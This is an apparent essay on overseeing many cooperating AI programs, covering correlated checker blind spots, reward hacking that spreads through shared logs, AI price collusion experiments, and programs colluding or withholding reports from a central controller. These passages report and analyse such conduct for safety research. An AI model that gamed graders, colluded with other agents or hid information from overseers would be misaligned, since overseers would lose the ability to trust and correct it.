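The bound also leaves out the centre's own mistakes. If the centre divides the job wrongly in 5 per cent of cases, the failure rate rises from 12 to 16 per cent. The check remains worthwhile until the centre gets the division wrong in about a third of cases.

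The centre may also catch a smaller share of errors as the programs improve. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weaker models make more superficial errors, such as contradicting themselves, which are easier to detect. Suppose a new freight model errs 3 per cent of the time instead of 5, but the centre catches only half of its errors instead of three quarters. After checking, 1.5 per cent of its parts are wrong, up from 1.25 per cent before the upgrade.

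### When the checker is a copy

The assumption of independence is the least realistic one if the centre and the programs are copies of one model. A confusing customs form that misleads the freight program would then probably mislead the centre too. Let *p* be the chance that a program gets its part wrong, and *q* the chance that the centre has a blind spot there, meaning that it would miss an error. Banu gives the probability that an error occurs and survives as

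*pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)),

where ρ is the correlation between the program's errors and the centre's blind spots. The table uses the earlier values, *p* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.25, and still treats the ten parts as independent of one another.

| Correlation ρ | Errors the centre catches | Deliveries with a surviving error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 56% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 37% | 27% |
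| 0.3 | 18% | 34% |
| 0.40 (the maximum here) | 0% | 40% |

The centre has the same number of blind spots in every row. A modest correlation between its blind spots and the errors is enough to halve the value of the check, because errors are rare and the blind spots only have to cover the few places where errors occur.

Correlation between the programs concentrates errors in fewer deliveries. If all ten always err together, 5 per cent of deliveries contain an error instead of 40, but each of those contains ten errors. This is much worse for ten ports that can cover for one another, because independent programs would fail at six or more ports at once about three times in a million, while identical copies would do so one time in twenty.

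Experiments confirm that models are more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had produced each answer. For all six, the odds of accepting an error were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the error was their own. A model that accepted half of the others' errors would accept 70 per cent of its own at the lower figure and 90 per cent at the higher one. Even when the proposed answer was hidden and the models worked out the question afresh, they repeated the same error, or a compatible one, 79 per cent of the time.

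Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested 37 models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) and found that checking helped least when a model checked its own answers and most when the checker came from another model family. Stronger models were worse at improving their own answers but better at improving answers from other families.

But a second model isn't automatically a good checker. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7 per cent. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so some of the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining two models. A weak outside model was no better than the original one.

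### Different models, similar mistakes

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recommends monitors from a different model family, because when one copy of a model goes wrong, the others are likely to go wrong too. This is sensible, but models from different companies can also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend, and also found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

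When judges tend to make the same errors, a panel of them can be equivalent to far fewer independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one statement follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. By a standard formula, *k* judges with average correlation *r* are equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones, so these nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

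A centre that measured only how often pairs of programs fail together would probably underestimate the risk that all of them fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, so no vote among them could have produced a right answer to those. That is 5.2 per cent of the problems, whereas a statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted only about 2.1 per cent. The size of this gap is uncertain because 17 is a small number.

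### How cheating spreads

Programs can also learn bad habits from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied one such habit, passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and registered the design and predictions of each in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one faulty test rejected every correct solution. Their instructions forbade them to tailor code to the tests but allowed them to stop and explain the problem. Making the faulty test pass counted as cheating.

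When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' earlier work. Of the agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted in this record, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33 per cent of team members cheated, even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and weren't given the sentence. A centre may therefore encourage programs to exploit its grading merely by describing how it grades work.

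In one experiment, catching cheats didn't stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the shared record also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, but can learn the method even from a rejected one. If so, the central controller should remove rejected work from the record, though Vaid has not yet tested this.

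Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent saw the previous work of six neighbours, without any labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Three rounds after cheating first appeared, it had reached 30 per cent where honest agents said nothing, but stayed at 12 per cent where they posted warnings. However, when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

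Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. In a test with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent cheated despite a warning. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96 to 68 per cent. A vaccine program that notices a false temperature record should therefore be able to warn the others before the centre approves it.

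Four fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, and no agent could pass every test honestly, so the temptation to cheat was stronger than in most work. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. This result may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

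The cheat among 100 DeepMind agents also spread through a shared record. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the agents had correctly solved 37 of 71 open problems when one of them found a flaw in the grader, and the team then "solved" the remaining 34. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that the platform automatically added accepted proofs to a library, where agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. These proofs redefined the symbols in a theorem so that it became trivially true, and Lean then correctly verified a proof of the wrong statement. The agents were copying what worked, which takes much less coordination than deliberately combining against the centre.

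### The flash crash and circuit breakers

A failure can spread faster than anyone can find its cause. Stock exchanges guard against this with automatic circuit breakers, which can help, as the flash crash of 6 May 2010 showed. Similar breakers have been proposed for DeepMind's sandboxed market.

The two main US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, later reconstructed the events. At 2:32 that afternoon, an investor began an automatic sale of 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The selling program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the selling program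 sold faster. Experts still dispute how much that sale contributed, but no program had to break its own rules for the episode to happen.

At 2:45:28 a circuit breaker paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. Many individual shares had no such breaker and kept falling, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices more than 60 per cent away from those moments earlier. The market-wide breaker never tripped, because it required a fall of at least 10 per cent and the Dow Jones index had fallen about 9 per cent. Regulators later introduced breakers for individual shares.

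A global AI would likewise need breakers close to where problems start, as well as one for the whole system. For example, a breaker could stop the freight program from changing more than a fifth of its routes in an hour. The breaker would rely only on a count of the changes, so it would still work even if the central controller had the same error that led the program to make them.

Breakers also do damage when they trip unnecessarily. If one checks the freight program every minute and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each time, it will stop freight about once a week. A power grid can't pause for five seconds as traders can, so a breaker on the grid program has to hand control to something simpler, such as the governors on the generators. Programs may also react to the prospect of a stop. In January 2016 China introduced a breaker that closed its stock markets for the day after a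 7 per cent fall. The breaker closed the markets twice in four days, and the regulator suspended it, partly because investors had rushed to sell before it tripped. A vaccine program that expected a freight stop might hoard lorries in the same way.

### What prevention costs

Using several models usually means giving some of the work to a worse one. Suppose the best freight model fails on 5 per cent of days and the second best on 8 per cent, and a failure affects every port that uses the model. If every port uses the best model, the average failure rate is 5 per cent. Splitting the ports equally between the two raises the average to 6.5 per cent, but the chance that all ports fail on the same day drops from 5 per cent to 0.4 per cent if the models err independently. If their errors are correlated, the drop is smaller and the average is still 6.5 per cent. Voting can also be less accurate than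 using the best model alone. In one of Kohli's tests, the panel of nine was right 77.7 per cent of the time and its best member 84.2 per cent. Diversity is therefore easier to justify as protection against simultaneous failures than as a way to improve average results.

Isolation prevents programs from copying each other's mistakes, but it also prevents them from sharing discoveries and warnings. The agents that worked fastest in earlier experiments did so by using a shared log, and the cheats spread through the same kind of channel. Restarting programs between tasks is a milder form of isolation. In Vaid's experiments, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, 39 per cent cheated, close to the 32 per cent among agents whose first problem had come with an empty record.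 However, the fresh agent loses any useful experience that the notes leave out.

The centre can also keep the shared record but control what enters it. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. The filter kept the false claim out of the final result in at least 89 per cent of runs. Both measures slow honest work, and a filter that handles every message becomes another centre, so its mistakes reach every program.

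Staged rollout means installing an update in a few places first. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. A trial on a few machines would have revealed that fault within minutes, but rare faults take much longer to find. Suppose an update to the freight program spoils one shipment per port every 500 days on average. A week's trial at 10 of 1,000 ports would give only a 13 per cent chance of seeing the fault. A 95 per cent chance would require about 1,500 days of operation, added up across the ports in the trial, which would take ten ports five months.

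If the update is good, that delay also causes losses. For example, if the update would save one shipment per port every 500 days, withholding it from the other 990 ports for five months would lose about 300 shipments. Some faults also appear only at full scale. An update that sends ships through a quiet canal may work perfectly at ten ports but jam the canal at a thousand.

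## Could the programs combine against the centre?

The agents that copied each other's cheats did not need a common plan. A more serious problem would be programs combining against the centre, which could happen in three ways. Programs could collude, which means cooperating for their own benefit at the expense of the people they work for. The freight and vaccine programs, for instance, might confirm each other's false reports so that both keep more lorries. Individual programs could also develop goals wider than their tasks. A freight program might start securing port contracts and computers for next year, and other programs would then be useful allies. Finally, the rules for combining the programs' decisions could turn the group against the centre even if no program had that aim.

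### Why collusion might be fragile

Several of the proposed designs use AI systems to check other AI systems. A common objection is that very capable systems would cooperate to deceive the people relying on them. Drexler answered that nobody had made an explicit argument for this, and that designers can create conditions in which collusion tends to fail:

- There are many programs, and the plot fails if even one of them refuses to join.
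- The programs differ in their training, information and goals, and some have the job of finding fault with the others.
- Each program makes a single decision, with no memory of earlier ones, and sees little of what the others do.
- The programs lack shared knowledge of their situation, so none can be sure how the others would act.

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler added that information should pass between programs only through limited channels. Developers have other reasons to build systems this way. Competing proposals and independent critics improve answers, and programs without memory give more stable results.

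Having several critics can make it unprofitable to buy their silence. Suppose the freight program would gain 30 from a false report, and any critic that exposes the report earns 10. With one critic, the freight program could offer 15 for its silence, and both would be better off. With four critics, it would have to offer each at least 10, because any one of them could earn that much by speaking up while the others kept quiet. The bribes would total at least 40, more than the 30 it would gain. The freight program would also need a way to pay, and a critic with no memory and no future dealings with it could not collect a payment promised for later.

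### Present systems against these conditions

Diversity is the condition that present systems meet least well. In the economy of language models, for example, all the agents ran on one model. Suppose a plot needs 20 programs to keep it secret, and each has a 10 per cent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the plot stays secret with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If all 20 are copies that decide alike, the probability is 90 per cent. With four different models and five copies of each, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. A centre should therefore count all the copies of a model as one program when it estimates how likely a plot is to be exposed.

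Models from different companies also share a lot of knowledge, because they learn from much of the same text. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that this text includes textbook accounts of how small groups of sellers compete. Programs may therefore have learned how cartels work before they first interact.

Agents in present teams also rarely make single decisions without memory. They work on long tasks, keep notes and read shared logs. The freight and vaccine programs would deal with each other thousands of times a day, so each could reward cooperation and punish defection. A centre could erase their memories and restrict their communication, but this would slow the work. Agents can sometimes coordinate without anyone noticing. Preventing all cooperation would also stop the programs from jointly resisting a centre that exceeded its authority.

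Rewards for exposing others are easier to arrange, and some models report problems without them, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiments. But the problem it reported was a fault in somebody else's test, and the model had nothing to gain by hiding it.

Adding programs can make a plot harder or easier, depending on how many it needs. If it needs all of them, each addition makes it harder. Suppose instead that any three programs could do serious damage together, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of being willing. The chance that at least three are willing is 32 per cent among ten programs but 79 per cent among 20. Dictators often keep their inner circles small for a similar reason. Having many programs is therefore safe only if no small group of them controls enough to do serious damage.

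### Could capable programs strike a bargain?

Critics of Drexler's argument reply that rivals can still gain by cooperating against a third party. Suppose the centre controls 60 of 100 units of computing power, and the grid and freight programs have 20 each. The two programs compete for every unit, but if they took the centre's share and split everything equally, each would have 50. Even tossing a coin for all 100 units would give each program 50 on average. Cooperation would be useless to them only if their goals were exactly opposed, so that whatever helped one hurt the other equally. Developers can set up a contest like that for a single task, but they don't know how to give two trained models exactly opposite goals in every situation.

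Conspirators normally have to worry about betrayal after they win. Very capable programs might avoid this by inspecting each other's code, or by jointly building a successor that pursues a mixture of their aims. Suppose two programs had an even chance of winning a fight over the 100 units, and the fight would destroy 20 of them. Each could expect 40 units on average from fighting, so both would prefer a successor that gave each more than 40 units' worth of what it wanted. People might be unable to join such a bargain, because they could not verify the programs' intentions or prove their own. On this view, the programs' initial rivalry matters less as they become more capable.

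The reply depends on programs being able to verify one another. Each program would have to predict what a partner with every reason to mislead it would do in a new situation, and reading a neural network's weights does not currently reveal this. Access to the code might not settle the question either, since the network's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers.

The programs also have no special reason to prefer each other to the centre. Suppose any two of the grid program, the freight program and the centre could overrule the third and divide the 100 units. If the two programs agree on 50 each, the centre can offer the freight program 60 and keep 40. The grid program can then offer the centre 50, and the bargaining can continue because every division leaves two parties who could both do better. Coalitions would keep shifting as long as the centre had enough power to be a useful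 partner. If some programs partly shared people's goals, they would be the centre's natural allies, though copies of one model would probably all share those goals or all lack them.

Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, which is more modest than critics sometimes assume. An example of an arrangement that fails doesn't refute this claim, but whoever builds a global system needs to know whether their particular arrangement will work. The claim is most convincing for a large group of different programs that each answer one question and then stop. It is much less convincing for two very capable programs left to deal with each other for years, and a vaccine program that runs continuously is closer to the second case.

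### What pricing experiments have found

If the centre buys deliveries by auction, the freight programs could try to keep the price high. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers hold prices above the competitive level without communicating. Researchers have tested this form of collusion on AI more thoroughly than any other.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, used a simulated market that shows how a high price can last. Four sellers each earn 0.20 a round if they all charge the monopoly price of 2.05, and 0.08 if they all charge the competitive price of 1.33. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34. If the others then charge the competitive price for ever, the cut has gained the seller 0.14 once and costs it 0.12 in every later round. Let δ be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. Keeping the high price is worthwhile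 if

0.12 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.14,

which means that δ must be at least about 0.54. If there is never another round, cutting the price is always better. This is why Drexler wanted each program to make a single decision.

*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates the idea of algorithmic collusion to around 2015. In the best-known early experiment, published in 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested Q-learning, in which a program estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error. Their programs reached high prices without communicating. They punished a rival that undercut them, then returned to the high price. In real markets, Lee recounts, Assad and colleagues found that margins at German petrol stations rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Some of the experimental results may have had a simpler cause, however,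 because programs that haven't explored enough alternatives can get stuck at a high price.

Language models later did the same. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues in which such agents reached high prices without any instruction to collude. According to Lee, this took only a few dozen rounds.

Newer experiments show that whether programs keep prices high together depends heavily on the set-up. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, first tested seven standard learning algorithms as sellers of identical goods. Of the 28 possible pairings, 25 ended near the competitive price, although some took millions of rounds. Language models that saw a round-by-round record of both sellers' recent prices, and set a new price every round, could keep prices high when paired with each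 other. When both models instead received only a summary and chose a range of prices for the next 25 or 50 rounds, they moved towards the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most, but the result supports limiting what programs remember and see. Consulting the model only every 25 or 50 rounds also made the agents cheaper to run.

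Keppo and colleagues tested the effect of diversity directly by running markets of up to 1,000 rounds with agents based on DeepSeek-R1. They repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini. They instructed patient sellers to maximise profit over a long period and short-sighted sellers to maximise it over a short one.

| Sellers | Price relative to competitive level, DeepSeek | Price relative to competitive level, GPT-5-mini |
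|---|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| One with less data on its rival | +7% | +42% |
| A larger and a smaller model | +21% | Not tested |
| Three patient sellers | +36% | Not tested |
| Four patient sellers | +11% | Not tested |
| Five patient sellers | +3% | Not tested |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when sellers differ. The DeepSeek results support this, except that a difference in model size didn't weaken collusion, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one learned to follow. But the mismatched GPT-5-mini sellers charged far more than the well-matched DeepSeek ones. Diversity may therefore give less protection against collusion as models improve, although the GPT-5-mini tests had only five runs each.

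Using models from several companies does not reliably prevent collusion either. Lee tested the cheapest models from four providers as sellers and measured what share of the extra profit from full collusion they captured. Four Claude sellers captured 79 per cent, four Gemini sellers 72 per cent and four DeepSeek sellers 24 per cent. GPT sellers captured none, because their prices usually drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers together captured 92 per cent, while a market with one seller of each kind captured only 2 per cent. Neither mixture differs significantly from the single-model markets once Lee corrects for testing seven mixtures. The differences between individual models are better established, so a centre should test each model it plans to use instead of relying on variety alone.

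Lee's results also show how easily copies coordinate. Every Gemini seller in every market opened at exactly 3.00, and every Claude seller at exactly 2.50. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00. That price was so far above the monopoly price that each seller earned less than half what it would have earned by competing, yet the agents described the result as stable cooperation. They did not need to bargain to settle on the same price, because they were the same model.

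Programs can collude without fixing prices. In a 2024 experiment that Lee describes, two firms run by language models divided a market for two products, each withdrawing from the product that the other could make more cheaply. Two freight programs might divide a region's ports in the same way, leaving the centre with one bid per port. *Institutional AI* (2026) also cites work on collusion between different levels of a market, in which online platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of AI shopping agents. Similarly, a program that ranks bids for the centre could end up favouring the bidding patterns of the programs that submit them.

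It is unclear whether telling programs not to collude is enough. When Keppo and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini sellers that instruction, prices fell to or below the competitive level. *Institutional AI* tested a similar prohibition in markets where firms choose quantities. According to Lee, the prohibition did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. A centre would be unwise to rely on the instruction alone.

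Keeping prices high is very different from revolting against a central controller. The sellers were each told to maximise their own profit, and they could learn from hundreds of rounds in which a mistake did them little harm. Programs that tried to disable an off-switch might get only one attempt. But the experiments do show that agents can reach an arrangement that benefits them all and harms someone else, without exchanging any messages.

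### When tools become agents

A program that only gives advice cannot seize anything, so one precaution is to keep programs as tools and leave the action to people. The standard objection is that competition will turn tools into agents. Suppose two shipping firms have equally good freight programs. One firm has an employee approve every change of route, which takes ten minutes. The other lets its program act at once, so it gets a free berth whenever both firms want it. The first firm will either drop the approvals or lose business. The same pressure favours programs that can handle longer jobs. Unlike a program that answers one question, a program with a month-long job has a reason to secure lorries, data and computing power in advance.

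Pricing is already moving in this direction. Keppo and colleagues mention Anthropic's Project Vend, in which Claude set the prices in a small real shop, and Delta Air Lines' use of generative AI for some domestic fares. But Bichler and colleagues also describe commercial designs in which agents prepare price changes for a person to approve, so some companies still see value in human approval.

Drexler accepted the argument for decisions where speed is crucial, such as launching defensive missiles or trading shares, but thought that quality matters more than speed in strategic decisions. A system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, and a person in a hurry can pick one in seconds. People can also approve plans for fast responses in advance, as in US nuclear strategy. Drexler expected leaders to keep their authority over such choices, because giving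 it up would bring growing risks for little benefit.

Drexler also saw little demand for general agents with goals of their own. Customers want translations, designs and deliveries, and a collection of services that can build new services could supply all of these. Abilities that a task doesn't need use up computing power, so developers who want efficiency would remove them. This part of the argument looks weaker now that companies use one general model for many tasks. A freight program built on such a model comes with knowledge of law, software and persuasion that it never needs.

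Tactical decisions are also hard to keep separate from strategic ones. A freight program might choose 10,000 routes a day and slightly favour the ports with the fastest cranes. Each choice is tactical, but after a few years those ports have grown and others have closed. The centre never decided on this outcome, and may find it hard to reverse. Drexler conceded that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents. He also thought that people would probably build general agents unless somebody actively prevented it, because so many want it done.

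### When the group acts as one agent

A group can do something that every member opposes. Suppose the programs may withhold a report from the centre only if three conditions hold: sending it would delay vaccines, the centre already has the main facts, and the emergency rules allow it. The software that coordinates the programs takes a majority vote on each condition.

| | Would delay vaccines | Centre has the facts | Rules allow it | Withhold the report? |
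|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid program | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Freight program | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Vaccine program | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The group withholds the report from the centre even though each program would send it. An inspector who examined the programs one at a time would therefore find none that favoured withholding it.

Larger tendencies can arise in a similar way. Drexler noted that a system of services will tend to preserve itself and acquire resources, because services lose users when they break down and attract investment when people value them. He called these tendencies tropisms, a word for automatic responses such as a plant's growth towards light, and argued that they do not give the system a will, any more than an economy has one. This distinction helps predict the system's behaviour, since a system without a plan will not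 pretend to cooperate while it prepares to resist. But the centre could still struggle to shut the system down if a thousand programs had each arranged their own backup power.

In *AGIs as collectives*, Richard Ngo considered a collective AGI made up of many AIs that are each generally intelligent and fairly similar, perhaps because they began as copies. These members are more capable than those in the patchwork AGI hypothesis, which start out less than general. Ngo compared a collective with a single AGI that can do the same amount of intellectual work, and found that each has advantages.

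The members of a collective have to send each other messages, which people may find easier to read than the internal signals of one large network. Limiting the length of the messages might make them clearer still, though a reader of the essay pointed out that well-compressed messages look like random noise to anyone who can't decode them. A collective can also reorganise itself more easily. Ngo compares this to people, who find it much easier to improve how they work together than to redesign their brains. This flexibility could help a centre, but the programs could also reorganise in ways it did not choose.

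A collective may be harder to retrain. Developers can reward a single AGI for the result they want, but in a group it is hard to tell which member deserves the credit. One member's early attempts at a new skill may also disrupt the others, which lowers the group's reward and teaches that member to stop trying. For example, if the vaccine program tried a better delivery schedule while the freight program still sent lorries at the old times, training on the total result would discourage the improvement.

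Ngo thought a collective would probably pursue goals less single-mindedly than a single AI, because its members may have different goals. But competition between members could push the group towards dangerous behaviour, much as competition between companies has made people more dangerous to chimpanzees. Ngo concluded that the members' training matters most, and that for a given kind of training it is unclear whether a collective or a single AI is safer. This gives the centre no general reason to prefer many programs to one.

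It isn't always clear whether a system is one agent or several. The reader who made the point about compressed messages also suggested imagining that someone cuts every cable between two sets of computers. If both halves still pursue goals effectively, there were at least two agents. A grid program passes this test because it would still balance the grid without its links to the centre and the freight program. The decision to withhold the report would not survive the cut, because it existed only in the combination of votes. Researchers have also begun to measure coordination in whole groups. In work that Lee cites, Riedl found that coordination varied with the wording of the agents' instructions even when the agents could not communicate.

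The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group at Charles University in Prague is looking for a general theory of such cases. It calls the subject hierarchical agency, meaning the relation between an agent and the smaller agents that make it up, such as a company and its employees. Game theory mostly describes agents on the same level, such as two competing companies. The group wants a "vertical game theory" that also covers how a whole and its parts shape each other. Voting theory covers only part of this, because it combines fixed individual preferences into a collective one. The whole can also change its parts, as when a cult gains agency by reducing that of its followers.

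A theory of this kind could describe both failures that threaten a partially decentralised system. When the centre absorbs the programs, the whole gains agency at the expense of its parts. When the freight and vaccine programs form a bloc, they create a new agent between themselves and the centre, which competes with the centre for their loyalty. The group also points out that an AI may have a reason to make the people it serves more consistent, because consistent wishes are easier to satisfy. If the centre represents regions that disagree, a program that serves it faithfully might push those regions towards agreement.

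So far this is a research programme with few results. A follow-up in 2024 still called hierarchical agency a missing piece in AI alignment. One critic of the announcement argued that the boundary between developers and a single AI is far harder and more lethal than any other, so effort should go there first. If a single program is already out of control, a theory of groups will not help much. But solving the single-AI problem would not prevent the report from being withheld, because each of the three programs was already prepared to send it.

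## What would keep the centre within its limits?

A federal state faces the same two dangers as a partially decentralised AI. Its central government may overwhelm the member states, and the member states may enjoy the benefits of union without doing their share. The political scientist William Riker wrote in 1964 that the centre needs enough authority to provide common goods and police its members, but not enough to take over all public authority. De Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast (2007) note in *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* that easing either danger makes the other worse.

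*Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast, 1997), an early draft, uses a model to show that small groups can sometimes manage without a centre. Suppose each program can put one unit of computing power a day into an emergency reserve. Every unit produces benefits worth 1.5, which the programs share equally, so if all contribute, each gains 0.5 a day. A program that holds back keeps its unit and still shares the benefits of the others' units that day, but the others then stop contributing for good. If the chance of continuing after each day is 60 per cent, contributing is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.6) = 1.25. With *n* programs, holding back is worth 1.5(*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.25 for six programs and about 1.29 for seven. Cooperation therefore breaks down in groups of more than six, and in smaller ones if the programs can't see who contributed. A larger group needs a centre that can detect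 and punish shirkers, but the same access and penalties would help the centre take over the programs' decisions.

Language models sometimes need this kind of policing. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave groups of five agents 20 tokens each per round. The agents could contribute to a pool that grew by 60 per cent and was then shared equally. In some groups, a manager could punish or reward them. Agents running on Grok 3 contributed 16 per cent of the time without a manager and always did with one. But the groups with managers could also talk, and in another test talk alone raised Grok's rate from 4.5 to 95 per cent. A fairer comparison uses groups that mixed models and could talk with or without a manager. Removing the manager lowered the contribution rate by 9 to 19.5 points in the groups that included Qwen, the model most likely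 to shirk, and by half a point in the one that did not.

### A limit that enforces itself

*Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo, 2005) argues that a federation survives only if the centre and all the members have an incentive to keep to the bargain. Suppose the centre would gain 10 by permanently taking over electricity rationing, but would lose 40 if the programs jointly stopped following its instructions while keeping essential services running. If the probability of that response is *p*, the centre's expected gain is 10 − 40*p*, so the limit holds only if *p* is at least 25 per cent.

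The programs first have to agree that the centre has exceeded its limits. Suppose withdrawal works if at least eight of ten programs join, and each judges independently whether there was a breach. If the rule forbids the centre to ration electricity for more than seven days, each program might have a 90 per cent chance of recognising a breach, and at least eight would join 93 per cent of the time. If the rule only forbids "excessive interference", each might have a 50 per cent chance, and at least eight would join only 5 per cent of the time, so the centre would gain by overreaching. Small breaches are a problem even when the rule is clear. One extra day of rationing may harm the programs less than withdrawing would, so they let it pass, and the centre can then add another.

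Each program also has to expect the others to act. Suppose the centre backs down only if the grid and freight programs both withdraw. Each program loses 2 if it gives in to the takeover and 1 if both withdraw, but a program that withdraws alone loses 5, because the centre punishes it. If the grid program believes the freight program will withdraw with probability *s*, it expects to lose *s* + 5(1 − *s*) by withdrawing and 2 by giving in. It withdraws only if *s* is at least 75 per cent. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one in which both programs withdraw and one in which both give in. De Figueiredo argues that a constitution can favour the first by serving as a focal point, a publicly known rule that lets each member expect the same response from the rest.

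Finally, the centre has to need the programs. The loss of 40 might come from 40 days of poor service, at 1 a day, while the centre builds replacements. If replacement took 20 days, the centre would be deterred only if withdrawal were at least 50 per cent likely. If it took eight days, even certain withdrawal would not deter the centre. No national government can replace a province in a week, but a centre might install a copy of last month's freight program in an hour. The programs' bargaining power would then have to come from things the centre can't copy, such as ports, cold stores, computers and the people who run them. Local ownership of the equipment would protect the programs much better than a formal right to refuse orders.

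De Figueiredo and Weingast found that the centre takes a larger share of the gains when members would lose a lot by leaving, and when it created the members rather than the other way round. An AI centre that trains its own programs would therefore start in a stronger position than one formed by regional operators to connect programs they already had.

### Resistance and collusion

Programs that can withdraw together can also collude. Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion, such as short memories and narrow channels of communication, would also make joint resistance less likely. If these conditions reduced the chance of joint action to 5 per cent, the programs would rarely plot successfully, but the centre in the example above could safely ignore its limits.

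Buterin's 2017 essay on decentralisation discusses a similar conflict in blockchains, which are public records that many computers maintain together. The people behind Ethereum must coordinate quickly to repair a fault, but the owners of the computers that process its transactions must not coordinate an attack. Buterin suggested three responses: build a system that withstands harmful coordination, allow only a moderate amount of coordination, or make helpful coordination easier than harmful coordination.

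The last of these might work here if the programs could refuse an order jointly, but only in public. If seven of ten refused, the order would lapse and the previous arrangement would continue until people settled the dispute. The programs could block the centre's orders but could not give orders or take resources themselves. They might still misuse this power, for instance if the freight and vaccine programs organised refusals of every order that took lorries from them, so people would have to review the refusals.

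The experiments by Seyedin and colleagues give some support for keeping communication public. Without a manager, agents contributed 59 per cent of the time when they could not communicate, 92 per cent with public messages and 70 per cent with only private ones. Gemini agents did worse with only private messages than with none. Private channels also encouraged deals. Two of the six models offered private favours to win or keep the manager's job when it was unpaid, and five did when it carried a salary. A centre could use private favours to divide the programs. If a withdrawal needs eight of ten programs, the centre needs to win over only three, and if it stands to gain 10, it can offer each of them up to 3.3.

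Agents in these experiments rarely removed a manager. They voted every five rounds, but groups running on a single model never replaced the manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 8.3 per cent of their elections. Many of the groups were cooperating almost fully, so they may have had no reason to replace the manager. The result is still a reason for caution about relying on copies of one model to resist a centre, especially if the centre is another copy.

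### When the centre is better at everything

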